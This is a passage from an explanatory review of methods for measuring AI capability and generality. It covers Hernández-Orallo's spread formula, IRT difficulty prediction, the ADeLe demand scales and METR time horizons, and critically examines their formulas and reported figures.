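| C | 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.06 | 0.49 |

C now comes last, behind the agent that wins half of everything.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that if an agent's success falls off along a normal curve, the spread equals that curve's standard deviation. More generally, for any success curve that starts at 1, ends at 0 and never rises, spread is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the agent begins to fail. Agent A begins to fail at difficulty 1 on half of the games and at difficulty 2 on the other half, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Spread and capability are both in units of difficulty. An agent can gain capability without losing generality, since shifting the whole curve to the right leaves the spread unchanged.

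In the 2021 paper, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that generality cannot be calculated from slopes, because real curves are seldom smooth. This counts against the stand-in used for the games. One program for completing letter series has a curve so jagged that they decline to compare its slope with a human's. Such a curve may cross 0.5 several times, with a different slope each time, but the area under it can still be calculated.

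Because generality depends on the units of difficulty, comparing one test with another requires a rescaled version. This normalised generality is meant to run from −1, for an agent that succeeds only on the hardest items, to 1 for a perfect step. An agent whose success has nothing to do with difficulty should get 0. If difficulty runs from 0 to q, the squared spread of that last agent is Ψ(q − Ψ), and the largest possible squared spread is twice as much. The paper prints the normalisation as

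s = √[(S² − S²flat) / (S²max − S²flat)], normalised generality = −s

where S is the agent's spread, and "flat" and "max" stand for those two reference cases. For any agent more general than the flat one, the expression under the root is negative. For A it is −0.89. As printed, the formula can never give a positive value, yet every average in the paper's summary of results is positive. The natural repair is to take the root of the number without its minus sign and then restore the sign, which gives A a normalised generality of 0.94, B 0 and C −0.94.

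### Difficulty taken from the task

The 2021 formula works with any measure of difficulty, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer one that comes from the task itself, such as its size, the noise in it or the memory needed to solve it. With such a measure, an agent's capability and generality do not depend on the other agents in the table, so they can be calculated for a single agent.

In letter-series tests, for example, test-takers continue a sequence of letters, and the difficulty measure combines the length of the shortest solution with the logarithm of the number of computing steps it takes. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached a high capability, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the 48 humans. They solved some hard series that followed this kind of pattern but missed easy series that followed another. In a maze test with 496 people, about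 13% had negative normalised generality, meaning they failed more often on the easier mazes.

These are the average normalised generality and its correlation with capability in nine of the paper's comparisons:

| Test | Who took it | Source of difficulty | Average | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Length and running time of the solution | 0.41 | 0.32 |
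| Object recognition | Humans, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of scents to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Similar flowers of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Share of agents below human level | 0.88 | −0.01 |
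| Atari | 23 AI systems, one human reference | Rank among the agents | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| GVGAI competition | 23 programs | Rank among the agents | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The two iris rows use the same classifiers and the same flowers, but changing the difficulty measure reverses the sign of the correlation with capability. The most general classifier also changes, from a decision tree with a statistical rule at its leaves to a support vector machine. When difficulty is derived from the task, the result no longer depends on which agents are in the population, but it does depend on someone's judgement about what makes a task hard.

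That judgement of difficulty can be wrong. The designers of the competition numbered the five levels of each game, and Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, tried using the level number to measure difficulty. It was useless, because its correlation with the programs' average success was −0.03. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) instead describes each task by several demands and infers a separate level of capability for each.

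### The games again

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no measure of difficulty based on the games themselves, so the new Atari and competition values still depend on the population of agents. The correlations with capability are again close to zero. With only 23 or 24 agents, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so they are no better as evidence on the question about progress than the earlier ones.

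It is misleading to compare the averages of 0.78 to 0.88 with the 0.31 for people solving mazes. The rank version turns each game into a series of pass/fail questions about whether the agent reached a given rank, and uses that rank as the difficulty. An agent that reaches a high rank in a game has necessarily reached all the lower ones, so its curve has to fall, and its spread is the standard deviation of its ranks across the games. The calculation no longer takes into account how hard each game is, so it is close to regularity again, with ranks in place of scores.

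If an agent's rank in every game were pure luck, its ranks on a scale from 0 to 1 would average 0.5 and have a variance of 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the flat case. The repaired formula would then give a normalised generality of √(2/3), or 0.82. The human-level version has the same baseline. It defines a game's difficulty, h, as the share of agents that fall short of the human score, so if luck decided which agents passed, the chance of passing would be 1 − h, which is the same curve. The published averages of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.88 are close to 0.82. If they came from a version without the root, luck would give 0.67, and the agents would look somewhat more general than chance.

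Hernández-Orallo's 2019 study of the same competition supports the same conclusion with a different method. Charles Spearman, who pioneered the statistical study of intelligence, found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but that this link is weaker among more able people. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. If this "law of diminishing returns" held for AI, stronger programs would be more specialised.

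Hernández-Orallo calculated the correlation between every pair of the competition's 245 levels, 29,890 pairs in total. The average was 0.106, so doing well on one level did little to predict doing well on another. Splitting the programs by ability showed no diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo concluded that even the best programs were "not really general-purpose game players". The average is probably a little too low because some levels had no winners. Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results so that correlations could be calculated, and these levels became noise once every level was rescaled to the same variance. Even so, such a low average makes it hard to interpret 0.78 as high generality and is consistent with a baseline near 0.82.

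The results for language models are very different. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* reports strong evidence of positive correlations and a general factor among 591 models on 12 tests. However, a general factor describes a population, which can still include a few very specialised models even when the factor is strong.

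## Using ability and generality to predict performance and judge risk

Generality is mainly useful for prediction. The more general an agent is, the better an evaluator can use a task's difficulty to predict whether the agent will succeed. In the twelve-game example, Agent A won every easy game, so it will probably win a new easy game. Agent B won half of the games at each level, so knowing a new game's difficulty doesn't help predict whether it will win.

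This inference needs a difficulty value for the new game. IRT can estimate that value only after many agents have played the game, and by then the evaluator could have tested the agent in question.

### Estimating the difficulty of an untried item

In *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) predict an item's difficulty from the item itself, so new items need no test runs. They first fit an IRT model to a table of results. They then train an ordinary machine-learning model to predict difficulty from a description of the item, such as the pixels of an image or the measurements in a medical record.

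Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried the method on 18 benchmarks, which ranged from handwritten digits to theorem proving. On the 12 whose items are short lists of features, they compared the predicted difficulties with the fitted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for an IRT model that gives every item the same discrimination, 0.76 for the two-parameter model from the games study, and 0.65 when difficulty was measured as the share of systems that failed. They therefore recommend leaving discrimination out, and suggest that the extra parameter leads to overfitting.

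The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark of small pictures of clothing and 0.91 on one of handwritten digits. It was no higher than 0.12 on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, and close to zero on one of two sets of texts labelled by sentiment. The researchers count 15 of the 18 benchmarks as successes and have no good explanation for the low correlation on CIFAR-10.

Rank correlations make the difficulty estimates look more accurate than they are, because calculating an agent's chance of success requires an item's difficulty value, not just its rank. On a set of liver-disorder records, the correlation was 0.89, but the typical error was 94% of the standard deviation of the difficulties. Giving every item the average difficulty would produce an error of about 100%. The typical error averages 71% across the 12 feature-based benchmarks, so the estimates are better for ranking items than for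 calculating the chance of success on any one of them.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also altered 1,000 images of digits and compared their estimated difficulty with the error rate of a neural network:

| Version of the images | Estimated difficulty | Network's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −3.07 | 0.2% |
| Slight blur | −3.05 | 0.8% |
| Medium blur | −2.75 | 17.0% |
| Heavy blur | −2.45 | 76.5% |
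| Watermark that gives away the digit | −3.09 | 0.0% |
| Changes designed to fool the network | −2.77 | 100.0% |

Blur raises both difficulty and the error rate, as expected. The images designed to fool the network are about as difficult as those with medium blur, but the network got every one of them wrong. The researchers propose treating such mismatches as a warning, since a good system that fails on easy items may be under attack. This works only after someone has checked the answers. Before then, an evaluator relying on difficulty would have predicted that the network would get most of these images right. The researchers think the watermark shows up clearly too, but that is hard to accept because the error rate fell by only two images in a thousand.

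### Capability, generality and control

If people can predict which tasks a system will fail at, they can avoid using it for those tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo build on this idea in their short position paper *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (2020). They argue that discussions of AI risk conflate capability, generality and control, which can vary separately. They mainly use "control" to mean how reliable and deliberate an agent's behaviour is, but sometimes also use it to mean an agent's power over its surroundings.

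They define all three for a toy world. An agent moves around a grid one cell at a time and has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there until the episode ends. The definitions are:

- **Difficulty** of a grid: 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time.
- **Capability**: the area under the agent characteristic curve.
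- **Generality**: the steepness of that curve.
- **Control**: the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the states the agent is likely to visit, averaged over the grids where its chance of success is at least 1 − δ. Entropy is low when the agent nearly always takes the same route, and δ is a small failure rate that the evaluator chooses.
- **Risk**: the chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids.

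An agent that succeeds whenever the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised, perhaps because its training goals were usually there.

Some of Burden and Hernández-Orallo's definitions need correcting. An agent that solves every grid has a flat curve, so its steepness is zero, although they call such an agent very general. The 2021 formula based on spread would handle this case correctly. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also expect the random agent to have low capability, but by their definition of difficulty, its success rate is exactly 1 − h at difficulty h. If the grids cover all difficulties from 0 to 1, the area under that line is half the maximum.

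The definitions don't support their one formal claim, that more control brings less risk. Their reasoning is that an agent with low entropy seldom strays from a successful path and so seldom meets a pit. But an agent that falls into a pit cannot reach the goal, so in any grid that counts towards control, its chance of falling is already at most δ. Any larger risk must come from the other grids, which the control measure ignores. An agent that walked straight into a pit in every hard grid could therefore have both high control and high risk.

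The informal argument about generality is more useful. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that generality might increase risk in two ways. First, a system that can do many kinds of task takes longer to check. Second, at the same capability, a more general system does worse on hard tasks, where mistakes may be more dangerous. But generality also makes behaviour easier to anticipate at a given difficulty, and they find it reassuring to know that an automated assistant will work well for all easy tasks. This predictability also weakens the second reason, because people can avoid hard tasks more easily than they can guard against scattered failures on easy ones.

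Predicting success is also different from predicting behaviour. A club chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will win without foreseeing the moves. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that people likewise cannot fully predict what an AI system will do in a domain where it is more capable than they are, and that its solutions may have unexpected side effects. Even a system that behaves reliably can be dangerous if its goals are harmful.

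They report no measurements, even for the grid, so how strongly generality affects risk remains an open question. It is also the central question of *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the project, and Burden joined in July 2020. Its questions include what trade-offs are safe between general systems of limited capability and more capable specialised ones. The project description doesn't answer these questions.

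In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used generality only as a category. They distinguished a "menu system", which has a fixed set of tasks, from a "general system", which does not, and acknowledged that their survey did not fully cover generality as a quantity.

### Eighteen scales in place of one

A question can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge or because it needs a long chain of reasoning, and a language model may be much better at one than the other. A single difficulty value hides this. Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, look at how much of a task's difficulty comes from its language and how much from other demands, such as common sense. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation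 with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, go much further. Their team includes both Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. The method, called ADeLe, has four steps:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each of 18 demands, with levels from 0 to 5 and above and three example questions per level. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unusual the question is, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need.
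2. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the rubrics to rate every item. It rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and also estimated how hard each answer would be to guess.
3. The evaluator runs the model under test on the same items.
4. For each scale, the evaluator keeps only the items on which no other demand is rated higher, plots the model's success at each level and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

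For example, the open model Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, measured on about 3,800 items. It got 62% of those items right. If the evaluator added hundreds of copies of the level-5 items, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same.

As in the games study, ability is read from the point on the curve where the chance of success is 50%. The difficulties now come from rubrics instead of other agents' results, so adding a model to the table doesn't change the other models' abilities. Item discrimination is no longer included, and generality has no number of its own, although the curves differ in steepness, falling sharply for attention and gradually for knowledge of the social sciences. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues write that generality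 makes sense only when capabilities have matching demands or difficulties, and that the profile of 18 abilities could be a basis for measuring it.

The scales still depend on judgement, now mostly GPT-4o's. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, where 1 is perfect. A model's measured ability also depends more on the choice of items than Zhou and colleagues claim. Copying items doesn't change it, but replacing level-4 reasoning questions that need no special knowledge with ones that also need level-4 chemistry would probably lower a model's measured reasoning ability. Abilities above 5 are even less certain, because the set has few items that hard and the fit relies on an artificial point of zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight.

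The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's summary for general readers, *ADeLe*, reports that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that AI can reason, but only up to a point.

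### How well the ratings predict success

In principle, an evaluator can predict whether a model will succeed on an item by comparing the model's abilities with the item's demands. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4.

The main published results use a different method. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success or failure from an item's 18 demand ratings and its guessing score. The inputs don't include the language model's abilities. Good predictions are therefore evidence that the demand ratings are informative, but they don't directly test the ability profile.

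Zhou and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compare the demand ratings with two methods that work from the text of the question, a fine-tuned Llama model and a random forest using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The averages give more weight to stronger models:

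| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings predict performance better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar tasks, but no better on familiar ones. They also take far fewer resources to use. Their probabilities are more accurate on new benchmarks, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

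With an AUROC of 0.75, many individual predictions are still wrong. The decline was steepest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of items and too few very hard ones. Their explanation is plausible but untested, which matters because today's leading models are more like o1 than GPT-4o.

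Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The AUROC for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks is 0.85.

It is also unclear how much the predictions depend on these particular 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predict almost as well as the full set. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers then test which ones predict a model's results. This suggests that a simpler test could work, but it also weakens the case for treating the 18 scales as the true components of a model's ability.

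### Time horizons and easy questions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them on a single scale called the "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using recorded human working times for tasks such as software engineering. The ADeLe Team compares the time horizon to its own volume scale and argues that any single dimension gives limited predictive power. The time horizon closely resembles ability in the games study, since both are the difficulty at which the success rate is 50%. However, METR takes difficulty from human working time, so a model's horizon does not depend on which other models METR has tested.

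Like ability, a time horizon leaves out how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. Suppose two invented models both have a horizon of 16 hours, and their success follows the two-parameter formula, with each doubling of task length adding one unit of difficulty. A one-hour task is then four units easier than a 16-hour task. The first model, with a slope of 1, completes one-hour tasks 98% of the time, while the second, with a slope of 0.3, completes them only 77% of the time. Anyone assigning routine one-hour jobs would care more about this difference than about the horizon.

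Language models are known to fail some easy questions. Zhou and colleagues observe in their 2025 preprint that these models can solve very hard college-level mathematics problems but still struggle with some basic arithmetic. A highly general system would seldom fail in this way, but a system's 50% point alone would not show whether it does.

All these measurements describe existing models. Even demand-based predictions of a model's chances on a new item require its results on thousands of rated items, and each new model has to be tested separately. Forecasting future models requires a trend across models, and the ADeLe Team notes that AI researchers now use time horizons as an indicator of progress. Extending such a trend would give a likely 50% point for next year's best model, but not how steep its curve will be or which easy tasks it will still fail.
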